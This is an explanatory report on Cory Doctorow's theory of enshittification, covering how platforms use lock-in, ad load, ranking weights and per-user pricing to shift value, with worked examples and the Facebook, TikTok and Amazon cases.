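# Enshittification: how online platforms shift value from users to advertisers and to themselves

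## What enshittification means and how platforms earn money

Enshittification is the decline of an online platform in stages. The company first treats its users well. Then it makes the service worse for them to please its business customers, the advertisers, sellers, publishers and creators who reach people through the platform. Next, it makes the service worse for the business customers too and keeps the gains for itself. Finally, in the original account, the platform dies. Cory Doctorow, a British-Canadian journalist and novelist who has campaigned on internet policy for about twenty-five years, described the sequence in roughly these words in January 2023, at the top of *Tiktok's enshittification*, a post on his blog Pluralistic. He suggests "platform decay" as a polite alternative.

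### Where the word came from

The word "enshittification" is older than Doctorow's theory of how platforms decay. The Oxford English Dictionary, which added it in June 2026, has examples going back to 2013. Doctorow first used it in 2022, in a rant about the travel-review site Tripadvisor. In *Dirty words are politically potent* (2024), also on Pluralistic, he recalled that the joke amused people for less than a day, and that the word caught on only when he used it five months later in an argument about platform decay. He was unsurprised when readers sent him older examples. He thinks several people invented the word separately and that none of the earlier inventions spread.

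Doctorow made the argument in three pieces. He posted *Social Quitting*, about why people stay on social networks they dislike, on 15 November 2022, and the science-fiction magazine Locus printed it the following January. *How monopoly enshittified Amazon* followed on 28 November and is about shopping. His post about TikTok, from 21 January 2023, contains the short version of the argument that most people quote, and Wired reprinted the post as a 4,200-word feature.

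In January 2024 the American Dialect Society, whose members include linguists and lexicographers, chose "enshittification" as its word of the year for 2023, by 158 votes to 121 in the final runoff. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose it for 2024. *Word of the Year 2024* reports that the dictionary's committee and the voting public had agreed on a winner for only the third time. Doctorow published his book, *Enshittification: Why Everything Suddenly Got Worse and What to Do About It*, in October 2025.

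### A narrow sense and a loose one

As the word spread, it lost most of the specifics of its original meaning. The American Dialect Society defines it as the worsening of a digital platform as its quality of service drops. The Macquarie Dictionary's definition is wider, covering any "service or product", and gives profit-seeking as the cause. Dictionary.com's entry, *enshittification*, keeps the idea of a cycle, with benefits first and profit at the users' expense afterwards, but leaves out business customers. In DCHP-3, a historical dictionary of Canadian English, *enshittification* (2025) lists two meanings. One is a process on digital platforms, and the other is the ruin of useful tools or processes in any area of contemporary life, with a complaint about the supermarket chain Loblaws among the examples. According to Making Science Public's *Enshittification* (2025), journalists have gone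 further and applied the word to video games, television and American democracy.

Doctorow's book gives readers "explicit permission to use this word in a loose sense". He reasons that if ten million people use the word loosely and a tenth of them look up the theory, a million newcomers will have joined a debate that used to belong to specialists. A reviewer in Compact found the permission jarring in a book that sets out the stages so carefully. In a comment on *Macquarie's 2024 WOTY is "enshittification"*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, one reader called the word an unfortunate coinage because it sounds self-explanatory, so almost everybody gets it wrong.

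That reader has a point, at least about evidence. Something is always getting worse, so no finding could count against a word that means only that. The narrow sense, which Doctorow called the "more precise, technical" one in *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024), a talk he gave in Berlin, can be tested. In this sense, value moves from one identifiable group to another, in a stated order, and ends up with the company. If a feed fills with junk and no advertiser gains by it, that is a different kind of decline. If users and advertisers both do better as a platform ages, there is no enshittification, even if the page has become uglier. The rest of this report uses the narrow sense.

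The final step of enshittification, the death of the platform, is supported by the least evidence. In *Social Quitting*, Doctorow wrote that a "mass exodus" from Twitter and Facebook was under way, but Facebook went on to gain users. The earlier steps could still be right, because a company might move value from users to advertisers, then to itself, and carry on that way for decades.

### What keeps people on a platform

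Someone who opens Facebook to look at a cousin's photographs may find an ad for a local gym between two of them. Facebook connects users with advertisers and sets the terms for both, an arrangement economists call a two-sided market. Users pay no money, but the gym does, which is why Doctorow, in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024), describes business customers as "the people who pay the platform's bills".

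Each side's surplus is the value it gets from the service minus the costs of using it. For the user, Doctorow counts community, commerce and family among the benefits, and trolls, surveillance, ads and the risk of identity theft among the costs. The gym's surplus is what it earns from new members minus its advertising bill. The company's share is its profit. Enshittification in the narrow sense is a claim about how these three shares change over time.

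Facebook also has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful to each person as more people join. People join because their friends are there, which gives others a reason to join too. The gym also benefits, since it can advertise to more people. But few people join a social network because more gyms advertise on it, which helps explain why a new platform tries to attract users before advertisers.

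A switching cost is whatever a person gives up by moving to another service. On a social network, the main one is contact with other users, who would all have to move to the same place at about the same time to preserve it. Learning a new app matters less. Doctorow compares the problem to six friends struggling to agree on where to go for a drink; a Facebook user may have two hundred friends to persuade.

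Lock-in is what happens when that cost is high enough to keep people on a service they would otherwise drop. A little algebra shows how much room it gives the company. Let *B* be the benefit of staying on Facebook and *C* its costs, let *B′* and *C′* be the same quantities for a rival, and let *S* be the switching cost. A user stays as long as

*B* − *C* ≥ (*B′* − *C′*) − *S*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook gives someone a surplus of 7, a rival would give them 9, and switching would cost them 6. The person stays, because 7 is more than 9 − 6 = 3. Facebook could make the service worse until the surplus fell to just above 3, and the person would still stay. Without the switching cost, the person would already have left.

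*S* depends mostly on how many of a user's friends are still on the platform, so each departure lowers it a little for everyone who remains. Doctorow uses this to explain why Myspace, Bebo and Friendster lost their users so quickly after growing so quickly. It is also why he thinks a company must limit how much value it takes from users, because past some point even those with a great deal to lose will leave.

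A rival can also deliberately lower *S*. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, most of the people it wanted were on Myspace, and so were their friends. Facebook offered them a bot that logged in to their Myspace accounts, copied waiting messages into Facebook, and sent their replies back. This kind of connection between rival services is called interoperability, and it lets people leave without losing their contacts.

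### What decides who sees what

A Facebook user's friends, groups and followed pages can produce far more posts than anyone will read, so a recommender system, meaning software that chooses and orders what each user sees, selects some of them. Items shown because the software rated them relevant are organic, and items shown because someone paid are sponsored. The same post can reach some people organically and others through payment. In late 2024 Facebook invited the editors of DCHP-3, who run an account for a sister dictionary, to pay to have one of their existing posts shown unchanged to a few hundred more people.

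Ad load is the share of items shown to a user that are ads. In 2022 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post searched Amazon for "cat beds" and found that ads and Amazon's promotion of its own products took up more than half of the first five screens. This measure is slightly broader than ad load because it includes Amazon's own products. The organic results, Amazon's best guesses at what a shopper wanted, began on the second screen.

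The software also needs data to learn from, and it uses engagement, which includes clicks, replies, time spent and anything else a user does that a computer can count. Recording a click is much easier than finding out whether the user was glad of it afterwards, and much of the later evidence concerns the difference between engagement and satisfaction.

Doctorow gives two reasons why platforms in particular decay in the way he describes. They sit between two groups who need each other, and they can easily change who gets the value. A supermarket that wants to favour a supplier has to rearrange its shelves, but the operators of a feed can change a setting for some or all users and change it back the next day. His example is "heating" at TikTok, which Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes in January 2023. Staff could push chosen videos into millions of feeds, and her sources said the company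 had often done so to court influencers and brands. Viewers could not tell a heated video from one that the software had picked for them.

### How attention becomes money, and why ads can count as a price

Doctorow dislikes the phrase "attention economy" for a reason that is helpful here. Nobody can spend attention, save it or quote prices in it. A company that has gathered a great deal of attention still has to sell it to someone who pays in money, and for a free service that someone is usually an advertiser. The income from one user is then roughly

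items seen × ad load × price per ad.

Take invented figures again. A user scrolls past 200 items a day, one in ten of them is an ad, and advertisers pay $5 for every thousand ads shown. That is 20 ads and 10 cents a day. If the company doubles the ad load and the user doesn't react, it earns 20 cents. If the extra ads put the user off, and the user now scrolls past only 150 items, it earns 15 cents, which is still more than before. The change would stop paying only if scrolling fell below 100 items, half of the original figure. (This holds the price of an ad steady, which a flood of new ad space might not do.)

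A platform that earns money from ads can raise its income per user by getting people to look at more items, making more of the items ads, or charging more for each ad. Some of this need not hurt anyone. People may scroll for longer because the feed has improved, and a gym will pay more for an ad that reaches people who want to join one.

Amazon makes money by selling goods and charging merchants fees, but it too sells placement in its search results. According to Doctorow, its advertising business was bringing in $31 billion a year in 2022, nearly all of it from sellers bidding for that placement. He calls this payola, after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records.

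Ads are a kind of price even when the service is free, because they take time and patience, which reduce the user's surplus, the value left after all costs. Someone who sees 20 ads a day for five seconds each gives up 100 seconds. At 40 ads it is 200 seconds, and if nothing else about the service has improved, the user gives up twice as much time for the same thing, even though the money price is still zero. Economists say that the quality-adjusted price has gone up. Users may also pay more money if sellers add the cost of their ads to the price of their goods, as Doctorow says they do on Amazon.

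However, people sometimes want what an ad offers. A shopper looking for a cat bed may be happy with a sponsored one. Ads also pay for the service, and many people who would never subscribe would rather have Facebook with ads than no Facebook. Whether a given number of ads leaves people better or worse off therefore has to be measured. The best tool is a holdout experiment, in which a company shows no ads to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else.

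In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned that search engines funded by advertising would be inherently biased towards advertisers and away from consumers. They were describing an incentive, and its strength depends on what constrains it.

Doctorow argues that companies shift value to themselves once rivals, regulators, users with ad-blockers and their own staff can no longer stop them. A second account attributes their power to control over ranking. Whoever decides what millions of people see first can steer them towards whatever is profitable, and the income from doing so is called an attention rent. A third account treats the pattern as ordinary pricing, in which a company whose product depends on network effects starts out cheap to win users and raises its price once it has them.

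The three accounts disagree on matters of fact, including whether users end up worse off, whether advertisers, sellers and publishers are squeezed in turn, and whether competition is enough to prevent any of this. Amazon denies that its customers are worse off. A spokesperson told NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* that the value it offers them "has only gotten better and better over time".

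## How a ranking system trades user value for revenue

Most large platforms that take more from their users do so through the software that fills the page. Most companies keep this software private, but X (2026), formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code for its For You feed, so anyone can follow the steps there. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the code for its current system in January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to include the part that recommends advertising posts as well as organic ones. An update in May added the part that places ads.

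### From millions of posts to one page

The software first gathers candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then keeping the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This first pass is crude because it has to be fast. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) attributes the two-stage design to scale, since by the 2010s the largest catalogues held hundreds of millions of items and no single ranking model could evaluate all of them for every request. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

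For each remaining post, a second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it, following its author, blocking its author or reporting it. The post's score is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are positive for likes, replies and reposts, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.25. A post with a 15% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so it ranks lower although more people would like it. The company chooses the weights, and different weights could reverse the order. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts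 the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the list and keeps the highest-scoring posts.

Money can influence this score before any ad reaches the page. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped relying mainly on how often people clicked on videos and began to favour how long they watched. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature, which can both be true: clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time turns into ad impressions more directly than clicks do.

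### How an ad wins its place

Ads reach the feed by a different route. They first compete with each other, usually in an auction that the platform runs as the page loads. On X, a separate module then inserts the ads into the feed and keeps them away from sensitive content.

Bids don't compete at face value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describe how Facebook scales each bid by an estimate of how likely the user is to engage with the ad. Suppose a gym offers $1 for a click and the software gives this user a 2% chance of clicking. One showing of the ad is then worth 2 cents. A casino app offers $3, but the user has only a 0.5% chance of clicking, so its ad is worth 1.5 cents and the gym wins. The platform has a plain reason to do this, since an advertiser who pays by the click pays nothing when nobody clicks. Users gain as well, because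 the ad they see is likelier to interest them. (What the winner actually pays is a separate matter, and in Google's case a contested one.)

An ad that wins the auction may still not get a prominent position. The search engine described in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* scores every ad that could appear and gives prominent positions only to those above a preset threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, more ads appear on more pages.

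The platform then has to combine two lists built for different purposes. An, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Mechanisms for Ads and Organic Items in E-commerce Platforms*, explain that shopping sites traditionally gave the top slots to ads and ran the auction and the recommender system separately. Some now merge the winning ads with the organic items into a single list. In their model, the platform maximises a weighted sum of revenue and user experience, and it chooses the weights. Revenue from an ad is the payment per click times the chance of a click. They assume that users never get more value from an item shown as an ad than from the same item shown as an organic result.

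The number of slots in a feed isn't fixed. *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (2025) models a feed in which each ad reduces the number of items the user will go on to see. When no ad suits the surrounding posts, the platform may therefore earn more by waiting than by showing one.

### A score with a dial on it

The simplest version of the trade puts everything on the page into one contest, with

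score = user value + *w* × revenue.

The weight *w* is the most user value the platform will give up for one unit of revenue. At *w* = 0 it ranks by user value alone, and at *w* = 2 it will give up as much as 2 units of user value to earn 1 unit of revenue.

In a made-up example, a page has four slots. Six posts are worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 to the user and earn the platform nothing. Ads A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user, and the platform expects to earn 6, 4 and 2 each time it shows them, after accounting for the chance that the user responds.

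| *w* | What fills the four slots | User value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | posts worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 | 34 | 0 |
| 1 | posts worth 10, 9 and 8; ad A | 30 | 6 |
| 2 | posts worth 10 and 9; ads A and B | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | post worth 10; ads A, B and C | 16 | 12 |

At *w* = 1, ad A scores 3 + 6 = 9 and pushes out the post worth 7. Ad B scores 6 and stays off the page. At *w* = 2, B scores 10 and replaces the post worth 8. Ad C needs a much higher weight. At *w* = 5, it scores 11, more than the best post.

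Each added ad takes more value from the user and earns less revenue than the one before, because the platform shows its strongest ads first and each new ad displaces a better post. The first ad lowers user value by 4 and earns 6, the second lowers it by 6 and earns 4, and the third lowers it by 8 and earns 2. If user value and revenue are in the same units, their total is 34 with no ads, 36 with one, 34 with two and 28 with three. Only the first ad earns the platform more than users lose. A company that counts only its own revenue would still keep adding ads, unless users did something about it.

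Some real systems have this form. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, worked with a large Android app store in Asia and scored each results page as revenue times a weight, plus the number of apps the user installed, which stands in for user value. They randomly assigned more than five million users to see between one and six ads per search for 66 days. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% and reduced installs by 5%.

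With their averages in the formula, the best choice is one ad per search at a weight of 0.005, three ads at 0.01 and six at 0.02. The revenue figures include an undisclosed multiplier, so the sizes of these weights have no meaning on their own. The same data can therefore support the fewest ads in the experiment or the most, depending on the weight the company picks. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan suggest picking it by estimating what an extra install is worth to the firm in later purchases and loyalty, which reflects value to the user only indirectly.

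They also found a way to raise revenue without taking as much from users. On searches where the top ad rarely led to an install, extra ads brought in no more money, and sometimes less. So they built software that uses recent results to set the number of ads for each search term. Over a 22-day rollout, it showed an average of 3.1 ads per search and earned about as much as always showing five, with about 3% more installs. Rising ad revenue is therefore weak evidence that a company has traded away user value, because it may have got better at choosing where to show ads.

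### How far the dial can turn

So far, nothing in the worked example stops the platform from trading user value for revenue. If the user has a rival service worth 28, then by the lock-in condition the user stays as long as the page is worth at least 28 minus the switching cost.

With no switching cost, the page must be worth 28 to keep the user. The platform can raise *w* to 1, where the user gets 30, but at *w* = 2 the user gets only 24 and leaves, and the platform loses the revenue. With a switching cost of 8, the page need only be worth 20, so the platform can raise *w* to 2. With a switching cost of 13, the page need only be worth 15, so the platform can raise *w* to 5, where the user still gets 16. Compared with *w* = 1, revenue has doubled from 6 to 12 and the user has lost 14. The software, posts, ads and rival are the same in all three cases, so the difference in how far the platform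 can raise *w* comes from lock-in.

A better rival reverses this shift. If the alternative improves from 28 to 33, a user with a switching cost of 8 will leave any page worth less than 25, so the platform can no longer set *w* = 2 without risking the loss of that user. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI answer engines. In its model, the company decides for each query whether to put ads in the answer, and stronger outside competition widens the range of queries answered without ads.

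The example has one user, but a real platform has millions, with different friends, habits and patience, and a company can set the dial differently for each of them. Snap, which runs Snapchat, withheld particular kinds of ad from random groups of users and measured how their activity changed. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), it used the results to train 18 models that estimate each week, for hundreds of millions of people, how much each person is put off by a given kind of ad. These scores can be used to adjust the value of each candidate ad. Snap's stated purpose is to keep people active and so earn more in the long run, and someone who hates ads may well see fewer of them. But the same scores identify the people who will put up with more. The Asian app store refused to vary ad load by user, citing privacy and fairness.

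### What Google's founders expected in 1998

Google's founders warned about search engines funded by advertising in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

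In their second example, a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when they typed in the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to its own name. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary, and the company might have lost the income. In the four-slot example, the posts keep their true scores and the ads have to outscore them. A company could go further and lower the score of a good organic result, so that its owner has to pay to appear at all.

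Brin and Page thought users would struggle to notice this. They reported that the search engine OpenText had sold top positions outright, which caused an uproar, and that OpenText did not survive as a search engine. But they expected the market to tolerate a company that added a small factor to the scores of friendly firms and subtracted one from those of competitors. They had an interest in saying so, since they were presenting a rival built at a university, and their airline example is a single anecdote. Still, the small factor would be just one more term in the score, and nobody outside the company could easily detect it.

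### Why short tests mislead

Companies mostly decide how much user value to trade for revenue by running experiments. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets a change, such as an extra ad, and the company compares them with a group that doesn't. Extra ads earn money from the first day, but the losses come later, as people gradually learn to skip the ads or find other things to do.

Suppose a company tests a new ad for two weeks. The ad immediately raises revenue per visit by 5%, but it gradually reduces visits by 8%, with half of that drop coming in the first month and half of the remainder in each month after that. At the end of the test, revenue is up by about 2.7%, so the ad looks like a success and the company shows it to all users. Revenue falls below its old level in the sixth week, and after six months it is down by about 3%.

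The figures are invented, but the one-month pace comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Participants said that changes to content ranking on social media take about a month to have half of their eventual effect on the number of daily users. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most end within two weeks.

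The same experts thought outright reversals were rare. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, for instance, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. They suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. This is a fair objection to the view that short tests are generally worthless. But two months may be too short to show how rare reversals are, and the exceptions they listed include changes to content quality and aggressive charging in games, both close to what enshittification involves.

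- At Facebook, a random group of users lost the parts of the ranking formula that push down clickbait and low-quality pages built to carry ads. After a month they were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active than everyone else.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.
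- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their searches, and gradually came back less often.

Short tests of ad load can get the direction of its effect right but understate the size. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of ad load after a year could be more than double those at two months. A company that weighed the full revenue gain against the two-month loss would then have counted less than half of the loss at one year. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, LinkedIn engineers Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) called engagement and revenue "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives" and designed experiments to follow how members' behaviour changed over time.

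Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies keep them for their biggest changes, and teams usually stop ordinary tests that show a very large effect. The tests that run for years are therefore unrepresentative of all the changes a platform makes.

### Google's study of ad blindness

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google's search-ads group, addressed the timing problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to measure "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on ads after seeing poor ones, and its opposite, "sightedness".

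A long test alone can't isolate how seeing more ads changes users' habits. If Google shows one group more ads for three months and then counts clicks, that group sees a different page from everyone else and may also have acquired different habits. The page usually affects clicks much more than the habits do, and its effect shifts with the seasons and with every other update to the system.

Their first solution was to add a period at the end in which both groups saw identical pages. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned during the test. This worked reliably, but it meant waiting months for an answer.

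The second solution measured learning every day. Google identified users by cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day the team drew a new random set of cookies from a large pool that had almost always seen the ordinary page, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. They compared this set with the group that had been seeing the extra ads all along. Both groups saw the same page that day, so a difference in their clicking measured learning.

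The team followed ten changes to ad load and ranking in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, along similar curves. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team's conference paper, attributes blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads people had seen earlier, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. When asked whether the result was just a quirk of long-lived cookies, the team thought this unlikely, since there would be no reason for such a quirk to vary with ad quality.

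Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing its ad-ranking formula to account for an ad's long-term effect, with more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues reported that both the user experience and the business benefited, and they called the idea that more ads mean more money "misguided" in the long term.

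This is the best historical evidence that a company can shift the balance back toward users out of self-interest, once it measures for long enough. However, it is Google's own account, gives no revenue figures, and covers ads on the search pages of the early 2010s. The researchers had few data points because each required a study of about three months, and they found the effects of changes to the page's look much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads. Google researchers have since applied the idea to the ad auction itself. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a design that weighs how showing an ad now will affect the user's later behaviour. To use it, a platform would have to track each user's state, which raises privacy questions.

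### What a long test can miss

Even a three-month test usually covers only one change, and a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs 10,000 or more experiments a year. Many changes could each pass their tests and together make the service much worse. Sigerson and colleagues do not examine this combined effect. Google staff (2023) raised a similar concern about advertisers in an internal document, writing that the effects of successive pricing changes might appear on timeframes they couldn't track.

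Tests that follow users can also miss effects on creators. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform where users leave if the recommended posts suit them too poorly and creators leave if their audience gets too small. Always showing users their favourite creators can leave a small creator with too few viewers, and when that creator leaves, the people who depended on them may leave too. In the worst case, the platform keeps almost none of the engagement it would have kept with a system that accounted for departures. The model has no ads, so a platform can damage itself this way even at *w* = 0.

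A company also cannot always undo the damage. In the simulations in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, ad-heavy answer engines earned more at first and then lost users. Switching later to answers without ads did not recover what they would have gained by having no ads from the start.

A loss to users is hardest to detect when they stay despite it. In the four-slot example with a switching cost of 13, moving from *w* = 0 to *w* = 5 cuts the user's value from 34 to 16, but the user does not leave. If the user keeps visiting and clicking as before, no test of visits or clicks will detect the loss, however long it runs. Lock-in therefore makes long-term tests less able to protect users, because these tests rely on users reacting to a loss.

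To find out how much users value a platform, someone has to ask them. Facebook can compare the answers of users who see ads with those of users who don't, because since 2013 it has kept ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. It assigns each person to a group when they join and never moves them. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people in both groups money to give up Facebook for a month, and found no significant difference between the groups in how much money people required.

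## Doctorow's view that platforms squeeze when nothing stops them

A company can put more weight on revenue whenever it likes, so that ability alone doesn't explain why so many platforms did so in the same years. Doctorow argues that something used to stop them. In a 2026 interview on the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast, he said that any company would ideally charge an infinite price and pay nothing for its inputs. How far it goes depends on the consequences it fears, and he thinks tech companies have much less to fear than they once did.

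Doctorow first attributed enshittification to the way platforms are built. His January 2023 post about TikTok on Pluralistic called it "seemingly inevitable". On that account, any platform should decay once people are locked in, whatever the law or the competition. Four weeks later, in *Configurability for Me, But Not For Thee* (2023), he added mergers and political influence to the causes. By January 2024 he had a list of four checks on platforms that had failed. In *What to do when your internet is beginning to smell*, a review of Doctorow's book, Brooker (2025) describes the book as arguing that enshittification is not inevitable, because governments made choices that let it happen and could make others.

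### Facebook

Doctorow gives his fullest account of the Facebook case in his Berlin lecture, published on Pluralistic. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, it promised not to spy on its users and to show them only posts from people they had chosen to follow. Investors paid for this until users were locked in.

Facebook then used that hold to attract advertisers and publishers. It sold advertisers cheap ads targeted with the personal data it had promised not to collect, and spent heavily to make sure real people saw them. It also sent publishers readers for free. A newspaper could post a short excerpt with a link, and Facebook would show it to people who had never asked for it. Users' feeds got worse, and advertisers and publishers came to depend on reaching those users.

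In the third stage, Facebook took value back from everybody. It cut posts from followed accounts to a tiny share of the feed and filled the space with ads and promoted posts. Advertisers paid more, but fewer of their ads reached people because Facebook did less about fraud. Publishers had to post longer and longer excerpts before Facebook would show them, until they were posting whole articles. Then Facebook began to penalise links back to the publishers' sites. According to NPR's summary of the book, it also charged publishers to "boost" posts to people who already followed them.

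Doctorow told Lorite Chinchón (2026), in *'Enshittification' reaches social media*, that for Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk "your 'friends' are a burden". On the four-slot page, a friend's post earns the platform nothing and takes up a slot that could hold an ad.

Users may be slow to notice the change because the buttons stay the same. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), a paper on software design, points out that "following" someone once meant receiving their posts and later meant receiving only those the algorithm let through. The paper suggests that a company can keep this up as long as people keep acting on the old meaning.

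In Doctorow's account, Facebook ends up leaving just enough value in the service "to keep users glued to one another", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quotes from his book. In the lock-in condition, this means users get a surplus barely above what a rival offers minus the switching cost. Doctorow calls this equilibrium "brittle" because users who hate a service are so close to leaving it that one scandal could start an exodus.

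An outsider with the right data could measure every step here: the share of the feed that comes from friends, the price of an ad, the rate of fraud, and the traffic that publishers receive. The lecture gives no figures for these and no dates for the steps after 2006. Meta did not respond when NPR asked it about the book's claims.

### TikTok and the teddy bear

The TikTok case is at an earlier stage, but the evidence for what has happened so far is firmer. TikTok won a huge audience because its feed was unusually good at predicting what people wanted to watch. In 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed the heating tool. According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, staff typed in the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system made sure it got them.

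Search Engine Journal reports that an internal document put heated videos at about 1–2% of daily views, while a TikTok spokesperson told Forbes that promoted content was about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds. The first figure is a share of views and the second seems to be a share of videos, so they don't necessarily conflict. If both are right and cover the same period and countries, the average heated video got between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

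On WNYC Studios' *Enshittification Part 2*, Doctorow compares heating to a rigged game he remembers from a fair in Toronto. Early in the day, the operator would let someone win a giant teddy bear by throwing balls into a peach basket, so that others would see the winner carrying it and pay to play. A sports creator whose every TikTok video gets ten million views serves the same purpose. The creator starts making videos for TikTok first, in a format that is awkward to reuse on YouTube or Instagram, and other creators follow. Once TikTok has enough sports content, it can heat astrology videos instead. Nobody outside the company can tell which successes it arranged, and the creators themselves may not know.

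In the Forbes report, sources describe TikTok courting influencers and brands, which supports the part of Doctorow's account in which a platform gives before it squeezes. TikTok said it boosted some videos to make the feed more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. This could be true, since a recommender system has little data on someone who has just started posting, and a company with no plan to squeeze anyone might still promote newcomers. A digital marketer quoted in Search Engine Journal thought such boosting was fairly common, which makes it a poor sign of decline on its own.

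In January 2023, Doctorow predicted that TikTok would withdraw the free attention once creators depended on it, and then stop showing their videos even to people who had subscribed. Forbes did not report that TikTok had done either. The prediction is useful because it names a company and a sequence, so anyone with data on creators' reach could check it.

### Twiddling

Doctorow calls the mechanism behind both cases "twiddling". In his Locus essay, he defines it as a platform's ability to change prices, rankings and other important terms from moment to moment and for each user separately.

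Doctorow argues that the tricks are old and that software has made them easier. A railway baron who wanted to ruin a ferry company had to lay track beside the river, whereas Amazon could change its prices with a few clicks. When the owners of Diapers.com refused to sell the company to Amazon, Amazon cut its own diaper prices and, by Doctorow's account, lost $100 million selling below cost until the smaller company gave in. Amazon then raised its prices again.

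Changing terms for each person separately was once close to impossible. A coal-mine owner might have wanted to do it, but couldn't have paid for the clerks and didn't have the data. Doctorow's main example of the practice today is Uber, which he explains using the scholar Veena Dubal's idea of "algorithmic wage discrimination". Drivers who turn down a lot of jobs get better offers. As they accept more, and give up the other work that let them be choosy, the software lowers the offers in small steps. He says that apps supplying hospitals with temporary nurses go further by looking up a nurse's credit card debt before deciding how little to offer.

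He concludes from the nurses' case that, beyond a certain point, a company can't squeeze people harder without surveillance, because it has to know how much each person will tolerate. An example with invented numbers shows why. A feed creates 10 units of value for each of three users, and the company decides how much of it to keep. Ana has few friends there and leaves if she gets less than 8. Ben leaves if he gets less than 5. Cara's whole family is on the service, so she leaves only if she gets less than 1.

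| What the company offers | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cara gets | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to everyone | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 to everyone | leaves | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 to everyone | leaves | leaves | 1 | 9 |
| A separate deal for each | 8 | 5 | 1 | 16 |

If the company offers everyone the same deal, it earns the most by giving each user 5 units and losing Ana. With separate deals, it keeps all three users and earns 16 units, 6 more than with a single deal. Ben still gets 5, but Cara, who has the most to lose by leaving, drops from 5 to 1. The company gains 4 units from Cara's smaller share and 2 from keeping Ana.

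Doctorow thinks Facebook does something like this. In a passage quoted by glinden (2023), he writes that when a user begins to drift away, the software can put more of the posts they asked for back into the feed. Snap's weekly estimates of how much each person minds ads show that a company can make such estimates, but not that Facebook uses them in this way, and Doctorow offers no internal evidence that it does.

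Doctorow doesn't object to every adjustment platforms make. He writes in *Configurability for Me* that twiddling both improves and worsens platforms, and he complains that users cannot adjust anything in return.

### The four checks

In the Berlin lecture, Doctorow names four things that used to make twiddling against users risky: competition, regulation, what he calls self-help, and workers.

**Competition.** A company will be careful about making its product worse if it expects customers to leave as a result. Doctorow blames the loss of this check on a change in competition enforcement that he dates to the Reagan years. The legal scholar Robert Bork had argued that a monopoly is usually a sign of an efficient company, and that the law should step in only when consumers are measurably harmed. Regulators then let companies buy their rivals. When Facebook users began moving to Instagram, Facebook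 bought Instagram, and Doctorow quotes Zuckerberg's remark that "it is better to buy than to compete".

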